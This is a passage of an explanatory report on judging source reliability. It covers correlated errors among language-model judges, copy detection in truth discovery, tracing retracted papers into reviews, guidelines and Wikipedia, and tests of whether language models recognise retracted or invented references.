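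Estimating ρ also requires a track record on many claims with known answers. People checking a single claim rarely have one, but researchers who use language models as judges do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs, and compared the labels with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. A second method, which doesn't assume equal correlations, gave 2.16. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent expected from independent judges of the same quality.

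Stronger models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each picked the better of two responses 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Asking several models whether a claim is true therefore provides much less evidence than the same number of independent checks. Hossain and colleagues also warn against using this effective number to predict how often a majority vote will be right. When they concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions got worse.

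### Shared mistakes reveal copying

When nobody knows who copied whom, shared mistakes can reveal copying. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources may give the same right answer but seldom make the same mistake. For example, two students who write the same bizarre wrong answer probably didn't work alone.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this into a calculation. It compares two explanations for a pair of sources, that they are independent or that one copied from the other. Let ε be the error rate, *n* the number of possible false values for each fact (no longer the number of sources), and *c* the probability that a copier copied any given value. With ε = 0.2, *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.8, the figures are:

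| The two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | (1 − ε)² = 0.64 | (1 − ε)*c* + (1 − ε)²(1 − *c*) = 0.768 | Copying, 1.2 to 1 |
| The same false value | ε²/*n* = 0.0004 | ε*c* + (ε²/*n*)(1 − *c*) ≈ 0.16 | Copying, 400 to 1 |
| Different values | 0.36 | 0.36 × (1 − *c*) = 0.072 | Independence, 5 to 1 |

Two independent sources are both wrong 4 percent of the time, and when they are, they give the same one of the 100 possible wrong values only one time in a hundred. A source that copies another repeats its mistakes most of the time. One shared mistake is therefore as strong evidence of copying as about 33 shared correct values.

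The odds that two sources are dependent equal the starting odds multiplied by the ratio for each separate fact. Dong and colleagues started most of their tests with a 20 percent probability that a given pair was dependent, or odds of 4 to 1 against. One shared mistake changes those odds to 100 to 1 in favour.

The figure of 400 depends heavily on the claim having many possible wrong answers. For a yes-or-no claim, which has only one, the same calculation gives about 4 to 1. Some wrong answers are also far more common than others. Two directories can easily print the same out-of-date address without copying, and Dong and colleagues give a version of the formula that allows for this. Odd, specific mistakes, like the "Dr E von Wolf" of the spinach story, are the best evidence of copying. Misprinted references are also evidence of it, and *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* uses a model of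 them to estimate that people copy 70 to 90 percent of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

### Estimating truth, accuracy and copying together

The calculation above has a circularity in it. To find shared mistakes, you need to know which values are false, and to decide which values are false, you need to know who copied. Truth discovery, the field that works out true values from conflicting sources, deals with this by making rough estimates of everything and improving them in turn. Dong and colleagues illustrate it with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists:

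| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| 3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| 4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| 5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

Source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 added an error of its own. A majority vote therefore gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. The algorithm works as follows:

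1. Give every source the same starting accuracy *A*, such as 0.8.
2. For each pair of sources, compute the probability of copying from the values they share and the values on which they differ. If the shared values are much more or less accurate than one source's data as a whole, that source is probably the copier.
3. Take the sources behind each value one at a time and discount each for probable copying. The discount factor is the product of (1 − *cP*) over the sources already counted, where *P* is the probability that copying links the two.
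4. Multiply each source's discount factor by its accuracy score, ln(*nA*/(1 − *A*)), and add up the results for each value. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so adding scores is the same as multiplying ratios.
5. Convert the totals into probabilities, and set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it gives.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the accuracies settle.

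In the first round, the estimated probability of copying is 0.87 between sources 1 and 2, because they share three values, and 0.99 among sources 3, 4 and 5. The discount for copying is just enough to put Google ahead of UW for Halevy. Once the values that sources 1 and 2 share look true, the estimated probability that they are copying falls. By the fourth round, source 1 has an accuracy of 0.79, which is high enough for its single listing of UCI to outweigh three listings of BEA, and all five answers are right. After eleven rounds, the accuracies of sources 1 to 5 are 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21.

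The discount for copying has to apply from the first round of voting. Otherwise the most-copied source's claims win the early votes, and its mistakes then look like true claims that several sources share.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores, using the covers of 100 computer science books as the answer key. Majority voting got 71 books right. Weighting the stores by accuracy raised this to 79, detecting copies without weighting raised it to 83, and doing both gave 87. Adding extra credit for similar author lists brought it to 89. Majority voting among only the ten most-copied stores was right 58 percent of the time, so how often a store was copied was a poor sign of its quality.

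Without copy detection, weighting sources by accuracy can do worse than a plain majority vote. This happened in simulations where 80 percent of the sources were copiers, because copies agree with one another and so appear accurate.

The method is good at stopping crude planting but is still open to disguised planting. In another simulation, 1,000 planted sources that copied everything from one bad source couldn't overturn a single true value against 25 ordinary sources. But six were enough when they copied only half of their other values and chose the rest at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough when they copied 80 percent of their other values from a source that was otherwise always right. Falsifying five values took more than 700 of these more accurate sources, while 100 or fewer of the half-random ones were enough to falsify 50.

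### Knowledge-Based Trust and its successors

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied truth discovery to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They took 2.8 billion claims that 16 programs had extracted from web pages, each in a form such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The programs often misread pages, and their errors far outnumbered false statements on the pages themselves. The researchers therefore estimated together whether a page really stated the claim, whether the claim was true, how accurate the page was, and how reliable each program was.

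Knowledge-Based Trust offered an alternative to popularity as a measure of authority. It scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites for trustworthiness, and the scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's older measure, which rates pages by the links they receive. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. The researchers also checked 100 high-trust sites by hand and judged 85 trustworthy, only 20 of which had a PageRank above 0.5.

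But the model treated websites as independent and did not detect copying, so a group of sites that had copied the same error could raise one another's scores. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues described copy detection across billions of sources as an open problem. A billion sources form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs to compare.

Several newer systems built around language models also have no step for finding copied sources. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a model answers test questions from each source's documents separately. The system groups answers with the same meaning, takes a weighted vote, and raises the weight of sources that agreed with the winner, repeating this until the weights settle. For one politician whose claims fact-checkers had rated, it estimated a reliability of 0.175, against an actual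 0.165. But outlets that reprint one another would agree often, so the system would give them more weight.

Work from 2026 mostly simplifies the problem further. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a document's similarity to the question by a reliability score for its source. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting documents, also tests having a model rate the documents' trustworthiness before it rewrites its answers. Accuracy on a question-answering test barely changed, from 85.03 to 85.19. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a practical reason for avoiding the full joint estimation algorithm. The algorithm has to run repeatedly over all the data, but a memory shared by several AI agents must accept or reject each new entry immediately.

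Metales and colleagues are an exception because they make copy detection central again. But they look for copying in the text of news articles, and don't estimate truth, accuracy and copying together.

### Where the counting fails

If every source has copied the same error, no source gives a conflicting value, so the algorithm accepts the error as true. As evidence of copying, each shared mistake then counts as a shared truth, at 1.2 to 1 instead of 400 to 1. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that looking for shared mistakes is also ineffective when sources copy from a good source. A good source makes few mistakes, so its copiers have few to share and look independent. This is a serious problem for journals and encyclopedias, because the method is worst at detecting copying from the sources that people copy most confidently.

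A missing first source matters less when there is plenty of data, because two databases that both copied it will still share its mistakes. When Dong and colleagues removed the most accurate independent sources from a simulation and left their copiers in, the results were as accurate as before. But each source in that simulation gave values for 100 facts, and in the bookstore test they looked for copying only between stores with at least ten books in common. A single claim about spinach or lichens can't show a pattern of shared mistakes, so someone has to trace it by hand. If the trace ends at a lost text, all the texts that descend from it count together as one source at most. Nobody can examine how the lost text established the claim, so its likelihood ratio may be close to 1.

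Paraphrasing defeats methods that compare wording. The main detector that Metales and colleagues used compares overlapping five-word sequences. They edited reprints as newspapers do, by removing the agency credit and cutting the end, and the detector linked 92 percent of them to their originals. They then had three language models each rewrite the same 200 articles, and the detector linked none of the 600 rewrites. Comparing facts, as in the bookstore test, can still work because a reworded listing still contains the same wrong author, but software first has to extract the facts correctly.

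Metales and colleagues also tried a method between these two. If *E*(*x*) is the set of names, dates, numbers and quotations in article *x*, the novelty of a later report *r* compared with an earlier one *o* is the share of its items that are new:

*N* = |*E*(*r*) \ *E*(*o*)| / |*E*(*r*)|

A report counted as a copy if *N* was below 0.4. This threshold caught 91 percent of the rewrites by phi4, one of the three models, and 74 percent when phi4 was told to invent extra details. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17 percent of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, such as an agency story or press release, because journalists usually add names and figures.

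Each copy that a detector misses looks like a new source. If the detector catches 92 percent of copies, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 percent. A rule that accepts any claim with two apparently independent sources therefore becomes easier to fool as the number of copies grows. It also rejects every true story that only one outlet has reported. And it can't stop two outlets that agree on a lie and each write their own article. In a test that inserted claims into real news articles, such a rule accepted 99 percent of these lies. Language models that judge the reports also often count copies as independent sources.

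### Crediting a republisher who checked

Some republishers check what they print, so discarding every republication would be a mistake. Gustav von Bunge discussed the spinach figure in Wolff's compilation but gave a lower figure of his own, so he is a separate source for how much iron spinach contains. In other cases, whether a republication adds support depends on whether the republisher would have dropped or changed the claim if it had been false.

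Suppose a republisher's check is as good as the original newspaper's investigation and uses different evidence, so that a true claim passes with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. Let *k* be the probability that the republisher made this check at all, and assume that otherwise the claim goes straight into print. The likelihood ratio of the republication is then:

LR = (1 − *k* + 0.8*k*) / (1 − *k* + 0.2*k*)

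Starting from even odds and adding this to a first source worth 4 to 1 gives:

| Probability of a check | Likelihood ratio of the republication | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 2.33 | 90% |
| 1 | 4 | 94% |

Most of the credit comes from the rows near the bottom of the table. A publication with a general reputation for care might deserve a *k* of 0.5, which adds only six percentage points. Proof that someone did the check, such as a named witness or a fresh measurement, adds another eight points.

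Dong and colleagues use a simpler form of partial credit. A known copier that supplies 20 percent of its values independently gets a fifth of a vote. For a source worth 4 to 1, that is 4^0.2, or about 1.32, which is slightly higher than the 1.14 in the table. This shortcut makes sense for thousands of sources, where nobody can investigate each republication, but estimating *k* directly is better for a single important claim.

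A republisher should count as an independent source only for the parts of a claim it checked. If a reporter phones a hospital to confirm how many patients took part in a trial, but copies the treatment's success rate from the press release, the article is an independent source only for the number of patients. An editor who compares the article with the press release and finds that they match has confirmed only that the newspaper copied the release correctly.

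## Finding retracted work and the texts that rely on it

Some retracted sources are easy to find because public databases list them. The largest, the Retraction Watch Database, held more than 64,000 retractions in April 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). Software can check a collection of papers against it. Finding the reviews, guidelines and encyclopedia articles that relied on a retracted paper takes longer, because the database doesn't list them.

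### Checking a collection

Most journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that publishers register with an organisation such as Crossref. As Crossref's *Retraction Watch* explains, Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch Database in September 2023 and offers it as a free spreadsheet, which Retraction Watch updates every working day. Publishers also report retractions to Crossref directly. Crossref's *Ticket of the month* warns that some publisher-reported retractions are missing from the Retraction Watch data, so a check should use both:

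1. Clean up the identifiers. Strip web prefixes from the DOIs, put them in lower case, and add PubMed numbers for medical papers.
2. Match them against the spreadsheet's column for the original paper. A different column holds the DOI of the retraction notice. Blank cells, zeros and the word "unavailable" all stand for a missing identifier, so exclude them first.
3. Match them against Crossref's own records. A search there for retractions returns mostly notices, and the DOI of the retracted paper is inside a field named "update-to".
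4. Compare titles and authors for everything that still has no match.
5. Look for other versions of each retracted paper, such as preprints.
6. Read the type of notice. The spreadsheet also lists corrections, reinstatements and expressions of concern, which are warnings that journals issue while they investigate. Its coverage of corrections and expressions of concern is less complete than its coverage of retractions.
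7. Repeat the check on a schedule and save the results of each run.

Comparing titles is worthwhile because the records contain mistakes. In August 2026 the consultancy Tesseract Academy published *Science has no Shepard's*, a comparison of retraction databases. It found an Elsevier paper whose title begins with "RETRACTED" but whose status in Crossref is "retration", so a search for the correct spelling misses it. Such errors are rare, at 365 records out of 475,593. Missing DOIs are probably a bigger gap. Tesseract Academy counted 60,247 retracted DOIs in the Retraction Watch data, several thousand fewer than the number of retractions the database held in April.

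A journal's retraction normally covers only the journal's version of a paper. A preprint usually has its own DOI, and other copies remain in university repositories and people's saved files. *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* lists preprints, old downloads and reference managers among the places researchers get citations. Even the publisher's copy may carry no warning. One study cited in *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* found a watermark on only 39 percent of retracted papers in emergency medicine.

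What to do with a preprint depends on why the journal retracted the paper. Fabricated data are just as false in the preprint, but a compromised peer review, as with the wastewater paper, affects only the journal's version.

One check isn't enough, because journals often take years to act. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, studied 1,330 retracted medical trials and found a median of 21.3 months between publication and retraction. A quarter took about seven and a half years or longer. A collection of recent papers will therefore include many that journals will later retract. Journals can also reverse a retraction, and Retraction Watch has recorded 160 reinstatements. Crossref doesn't offer earlier versions of the spreadsheet, so anyone who needs to know when an entry appeared should copy the repository and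 update the copy daily.

### How far the databases differ

The number of retracted papers that a check finds depends heavily on the database. *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2023) combined the lists from Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science into one list of 49,924 publications. Only 1,593 of these, or 3 percent, were marked as retracted in all four databases, partly because some databases didn't cover all the papers. A better measure of disagreement is the 21 percent of publications that one database marked as retracted and another covered but didn't mark. Scopus didn't mark 32 percent of the listed publications it covered, compared with 7 percent for Crossref and 4 percent for Web of Science.

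Comparisons of more databases look worse, partly for the same reason. Salami, McCumber and Schneider compared eleven databases in *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*. According to Tesseract Academy, they found some disagreement about 92.64 percent of 83,317 items, and only 41 items that all eleven marked as retracted. The figure of 41 is less alarming than it sounds because few papers could appear in all eleven databases, which include specialist ones such as GEOBASE (McCumber, 2025, *Data for Appendix 7 PMID Duplication in the Union List*).

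Tesseract Academy compared Crossref, Retraction Watch, the free research catalogue OpenAlex and the medical archive Europe PMC. Of the 137,243 DOIs that at least one of them marked as retracted, 19.24 percent were marked by all four and 43.09 percent by only one. Much of the disagreement comes from OpenAlex marking 40,430 retraction notices as if they were retracted papers.

OpenAlex rarely fails to flag a retracted paper. Of 20,779 retracted papers that Tesseract Academy looked up and found there, only 22 had no flag. The flag is therefore good for finding retracted papers, but deleting everything that has it would also delete the retraction notices, which explain what was wrong. Comparing the flagged DOIs with the notice column in the Retraction Watch spreadsheet identifies these notices so that they can be kept. Other databases also flag notices as retracted papers. In a 2023 comparison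 of four databases, 59 of the 201 items examined by hand were notices.

About 97 percent of the retracted DOIs in the Retraction Watch data also have a retraction in Crossref. Part of this overlap may be copying, as it may be when newspapers agree, because Crossref began adding Retraction Watch's records to its public data in January 2025. A source field shows whether each record came from the publisher or from Retraction Watch. Crossref notes that the same retraction can appear more than once.

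People searching by hand can also miss retractions, because some databases don't label every retracted article. *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article* checked in 2021 how six databases displayed 150 retracted articles. PubMed labelled all 150 as retracted. Web of Science labelled 59 percent of those it held, Scopus labelled 50 percent, and CINAHL, a nursing database, labelled none of its 23.

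Retraction databases miss flawed papers that publishers never retracted, and publishers retract at very different rates. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) calculated these rates from 46,087 retractions. Tesseract Academy reports that they range from 3.97 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320.02 at Hindawi. A low rate can result from sound papers or from a reluctance to retract. ACM, a computer science publisher, made its first retraction in 2020, although its catalogue goes back to 1997, and describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". A search limited to retractions also misses papers that publishers only corrected, such as Elsevier's and MDPI's papers containing the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy".

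### Finding the texts that used a retracted paper

The usual way to find texts that rely on a retracted paper is a forward citation search, which lists everything that cites it. Google Scholar and Scopus offer this search, and OpenCitations provides free data for doing it in bulk. Someone then has to sort the results by how each text uses the paper. A review may have added the paper's data to its own calculation, an article may cite it in support of one sentence, and a third text may cite it as an example of fraud. Comparing each text's publication date with the retraction date also shows which authors could have checked for a retraction before publishing.

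The search then has to be repeated for every review that used the data, because a guideline often cites the review instead of the original paper. Wikipedia needs a separate search for the DOI and the title, in both past and current versions of articles.

Tesseract Academy examined 391 of the most-cited retracted works and found 43,683 citations made after the retraction, or 29 percent of all citations with a known date. The PREDIMED trial of the Mediterranean diet received 1,251 citations after its retraction in 2018, and Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism received 1,171 after its retraction in 2010.

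These counts include citations that criticize the retracted work as well as citations that rely on it. Many authors cite Wakefield's paper to condemn it, and some who cite the retracted PREDIMED paper probably meant to cite the corrected analysis that the researchers published alongside the retraction. Across biomedicine, though, *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* reports that more than 94 percent of citations made after a retraction show no awareness of it.

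### From retracted trials to medical guidelines

The best measurements of how retracted work affects the texts that rely on it come from medicine, where a systematic review gathers the trials on a question and a meta-analysis combines their numbers into one estimate. In the VITALITY project, Xu and colleagues measured how much retracted trials had changed those estimates. They screened 12,542 records from Retraction Watch and found 1,330 retracted trials, then searched Google Scholar and Scopus for reviews that had used the trials' data. They found 847 reviews, containing 4,095 suitable meta-analyses.

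Two groups of trained volunteers independently extracted the data from each meta-analysis. The researchers first repeated every calculation and reproduced the published result for 3,902 of the meta-analyses. They then recalculated these without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect reversed in 8.4 percent, so a treatment that had seemed better now seemed worse, or vice versa. In 16.0 percent, the result gained or lost statistical significance. At least one of these changes happened in 20.6 percent, and the size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7 percent. These percentages are adjusted for the fact that one trial or review can account for many meta-analyses.

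One example is a 2006 review of drugs for nausea after surgery. In its 19 trials comparing droperidol with granisetron, nausea was 36 percent more likely with droperidol. After the researchers removed the retracted trials, only three remained, and those showed no clear difference. The review had also combined eight trials to estimate the risk of dizziness with droperidol. All eight were retracted, which left the review with no evidence on that risk.

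However, removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can change its result, and the researchers did not remove sound trials for comparison. Removing trials retracted for data problems reversed the direction of the result in 8.5 percent of cases, and removing trials retracted for other reasons did so in 8.0 percent. The results therefore measure how much the meta-analyses depended on retracted trials, but not how wrong those trials were. Meta-analyses with few studies depended on them most.

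The change was large enough to alter the implied conclusion of 218 meta-analyses in 68 reviews. Xu and colleagues found 157 guidelines and similar documents that drew on these reviews, including some from the World Health Organization. This count may be too high, because a guideline can use a review without using the affected result. For example, a 2014 guideline on nausea drew on the droperidol review but left out the review's comparison with granisetron. The count could also be too low, because it misses guidelines in other languages and those that relied on a retracted trial directly.

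The study's headline average of about three contaminated reviews per retracted trial covers only the 312 trials whose data had been pooled in a review. The other 1,018 contaminated none, so the average across all 1,330 trials is 0.64.

Of the 847 reviews, 324 appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so a check against Retraction Watch before publication could have caught the problem. The other 523 appeared before any of their trials were retracted. They could have been corrected later, but *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5 percent of reviews were.

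### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors flag most hoax articles within a day, but they are much slower to deal with retracted sources. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 833 retracted papers cited on 900 English Wikipedia pages, for a total of 1,181 paper-page pairs. In 608 pairs, an editor had added the citation before the retraction. In 237, an editor had added it afterwards without a warning in the text. In the other 336, the text had mentioned the retraction from the start.

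The researchers then checked 824,079 past versions of these pages to see when editors fixed the 845 citations in the first two groups. They counted a citation as fixed if an editor had removed it or put a warning in the main text. By October 2024, editors had removed 464 citations and added warnings to 103. The other 278 were still there without a warning.

The median time to a fix was 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years, counted from the point when the paper was both retracted and cited on the page. It varied by subject, from 228 days in the physical sciences to 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences. Editors were faster to fix citations to papers that were freely available or had drawn more attention on Twitter, and slower to fix citations to papers that other researchers had cited often. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors find it harder to challenge a source that looks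 authoritative.

A program named RetractionBot adds warnings to the reference lists of Wikipedia articles, but these don't count as fixes because many readers never look at the references. Some of the 278 unfixed citations may therefore have such a warning. Editors fixed citations faster after the bot flagged them, so the warnings seem to help. They are less likely to help a language model if the developer's software strips reference lists out of the training text.

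Articles that cited retracted papers without mentioning the retraction had received more than 250 million page views by October 2024. Nobody knows how many of those readers reached the sentence that cited the retracted paper. The count is also rougher than the other results because it relied on a simple keyword search.

### What removal leaves behind

Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus contains 2,000 retracted papers, of which 1,800 are flagged as retracted. Suppose also that errors from each retracted paper have spread to five unretracted papers in the corpus, with no overlap between them. Deleting the flagged papers leaves 200 retracted papers and 10,000 dependent ones. This cuts the number of retracted papers by 90 percent, but the total number of affected papers by only 15 percent, from 12,000 to 10,200.

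Measured rates can replace some of these assumptions. At the rates Oppenlaender reports, a million papers would include about 400 retracted ones if all came from Elsevier, 1,770 if from the engineering publisher IEEE, and 32,000 if from Hindawi. Given the databases' gaps in 2023, a check of 2,000 retracted papers would miss 640 with Scopus, 140 with Crossref and 80 with Web of Science. These counts of missed papers are rough because the gaps include only papers that another database had marked as retracted, and some of the entries counted as papers were retraction notices.

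The figure of five dependent papers is the hardest to replace, because it depends on what counts as dependence. Dividing the VITALITY totals by all 1,330 trials gives these rates:

| Dependent text | Number per retracted trial | Number for 2,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Any text that cites the trial | 62 | 124,000 |
| Review that pooled its data | 0.64 | 1,270 |
| Review whose implied conclusion changed without the retracted data | 0.05 | 100 |
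| Guideline document that drew on such a review | 0.12 | 240 |

The top row overcounts, since many texts mention a trial only in passing, and it may count some texts twice because the citations came from two databases. The second row undercounts, since an article can repeat a false finding without calculating anything. The number of affected papers probably lies between the two, and five is a reasonable guess. These rates are for medical trials, and other fields may differ.

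Deleting every dependent text would be a poor solution, because almost 80 percent of the affected meta-analyses kept both the direction and the significance of their results without the retracted trials. The maintainer of a medical evidence collection could recalculate the others, or at least add a note to each review naming the trials that journals have since retracted.

### Whether language models recognise retracted papers

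In tests so far, language models have mostly failed to identify retracted papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test that Mike Thelwall, of the University of Sheffield, ran with colleagues in 2025. They asked ChatGPT to evaluate 217 papers, 30 times each, that journals had retracted or that had drawn serious concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a concern.

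That test shows only what ChatGPT said when asked for an evaluation. Konradin Metze, of the State University of Campinas, and colleagues asked 21 chatbots directly whether papers had been retracted. Their list had 132 publications: the 50 most-cited retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, his 50 most-cited papers that were still valid, and 32 by other researchers named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18 percent of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5 percent of those by his namesakes.

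The difference suggests that the chatbots' answers depended partly on the author's reputation. Metze and colleagues repeated the test on seven of the chatbots in July 2025, three months after the first round. Some answers now put papers into a new category, such as "worth double-checking", which doesn't help someone who needs a yes or no.

A test published in May 2025 found that ChatGPT used retracted papers on cancer imaging when answering questions. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* that it did so without a warning for more than 70 percent of the prompts. That figure is second-hand, so anyone using it should check it against the original test.

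Labenbacher and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recent. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary, then asked whether the paper was retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Claude 3.5 did so for seven, and Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT 4 for six each. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed as research tools, didn't answer all five correctly for any paper.

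The tools also included retracted papers without a warning when they gave overviews or lists of articles. Microsoft Copilot did this for two of the 15 papers and SciSpace for eight. Failing to find a paper counted as correct, so a low number doesn't prove that a tool checks for retractions. Answers also varied between repetitions. Consensus changed its answer enough to alter the score about a quarter of the time.

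The largest test, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026), also best isolates what models learn in training. It used three models with downloadable weights and no internet access. The test gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers retracted before October 2023, early enough for the news to be in their training data. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B classified the paper as not retracted in 82 percent of cases, Google's Gemma 3 27B in 84 percent and DeepSeek R1 70B in 88 percent.

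All three models recognised the same 14 papers as retracted, when about 0.5 would be expected by chance. The models had therefore learned something about particular retractions, probably from overlapping training data. But the reasons they gave were often wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of one superconductivity paper to fabricated data and poor reproducibility, whereas the journal's notice describes misreported materials, measurements and data processing.

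False claims of retraction were rare. Thelwall also ran the models on 34,070 papers from eight MDPI journals and got 28 false claims from titles and abstracts. Full texts produced 55, although nearly half of the full-text runs gave no usable answer. But even a low error rate is a problem when retractions are rare. The 28 false claims are about 0.06 percent of usable answers. At that rate, the models would wrongly flag about 570 valid papers in the illustrative corpus. They would correctly flag about 300 of the 2,000 retracted papers if they did as well as they had on famous ones, so most of the flags would be wrong.

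The models couldn't make up for this by judging the papers themselves. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear methodological errors in the MDPI papers, they reported such errors in 58 to 100 percent of the answers, depending on the model and journal. He spot-checked the reported errors and found that some didn't exist and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point.

All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to systems released in late 2026, especially those that search the web before answering. Searching should help, since a system that opens the journal's page can read the notice, but it may find a preprint or a copy without a watermark and never reach that page. Perplexity, which is built around web search, got all five questions right for only five of the 15 papers in Labenbacher and colleagues' test. Looking up the DOI in the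 Crossref and Retraction Watch data is more reliable and costs almost nothing.

### Deleting, labelling or keeping retracted papers

Deleting a retracted paper from a retrieval index is an obvious and effective fix. Labenbacher and colleagues think research tools can reasonably exclude retracted papers by default or label them clearly. For general chatbots they favour labels, because people sometimes have good reasons to ask about a retracted paper. For example, a historian of the vaccine scare needs Wakefield's paper.

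Deletion works less well in a training corpus, because the news stories, reviews and later articles that repeat the paper's findings remain, and a model trained on those still learns the claim. If the developer has also deleted the retraction notice, as a filter using OpenAlex's flag would, the model is less likely to learn that the claim was withdrawn. A keyword filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would similarly remove texts that explain why the phrase is an error. This is the main argument for keeping retraction notices and other explanations of errors.

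But keeping the notice somewhere in the corpus may not be enough. The papers in Thelwall's test were famous, and the models' training data very likely included many reports of their retractions, yet the models failed to connect most of those reports with the papers' titles and abstracts. Thelwall suggests that models may store such information in a way that titles and abstracts rarely trigger, or may not retain it.

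Putting the warning in the same document as the paper seems to work better. Three of the MDPI papers had been retracted and had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When the models received the full texts, they gave the right answer in eight cases out of nine. The sample is tiny, and it shows only that models can read a label in the text they are given, which doesn't mean they would remember one from training. The result does support labelling in retrieval, but every passage in the index needs the label, or it will be lost whenever the system retrieves a paragraph from the middle of a paper.

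A retraction doesn't always mean that the findings are false. Journals also retract papers over disputes about authorship or ethics, and they sometimes reinstate retracted papers. Of 98 reinstated papers in Oppenlaender's study, 86 were in Elsevier journals, according to Tesseract Academy. Anyone who deletes a paper should therefore record its identifier, the reason and the date, so they can reverse the decision. When a publisher keeps removed works in an archive that isn't public, as ACM does, outsiders can't check what a paper claimed or why later texts repeated it.

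For an index used to answer medical questions, it is safest to exclude retracted papers from the evidence but keep their retraction notices searchable. A general index can keep both, with a label on every passage. Deleting a retracted paper from training data is most justified when the paper's data are false and no warning can be attached to the text. Whether or not the paper is deleted, the notice should stay, together with the paper's title and main claim, because the claim will also appear in other training documents.

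## Checking for references and findings that never existed

A retraction check cannot catch an invented reference, because no journal can retract a work that does not exist. Careless and dishonest authors invented references long before language models did, but models produce them in bulk. *GhostCite* tested 13 models, most of them released in 2025, by asking them for lists of computer science papers. Depending on the model, between 14 and 95 percent of the references matched no real work. The models did worst on recent work, inventing 28 percent of the references they dated to 2000 and 99 percent of those they dated to 2025.

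### How an invented reference gets a record

A model that writes a reference without searching for it combines names, journals and title words that often appear together in a field. The result looks like a real reference, so an author in a hurry may paste it into a manuscript. In GhostCite's survey of 94 researchers, 41.5 percent admitted copying reference entries without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one.

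Once a paper is published, search engines such as Google Scholar index its reference list. When a reference matches no document, the engine can still create a record from the reference alone. This citation-only entry usually shows a title, authors, a year and a citation count, but has no link to the work. Anyone who later searches for the title to check it will find this record, and each new citation makes it look better established.

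GhostCite describes a 2024 security paper that cited a 2018 article about using heat maps to find tampered computer chips. Google Scholar listed the article because a consistent group of researchers cited it. But the volume and page numbers didn't fit the journal, and the journal's archives didn't contain the article. GhostCite's researchers suspect that the reference was to an internal or restricted document, so a language model may not have been involved.

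Real papers can also have misleading records. Sixteen papers in the GhostCite collection cited a well-known article on image recognition, "AugMix", under a title it never had, and Google Scholar counted 220 citations of the wrong title. The error probably came from OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, whose citation button supplied the wrong title. A citation-only entry may therefore refer to a work that is invented, unobtainable or misnamed, and the number of citations doesn't show which.

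### Estimating how many references are invented

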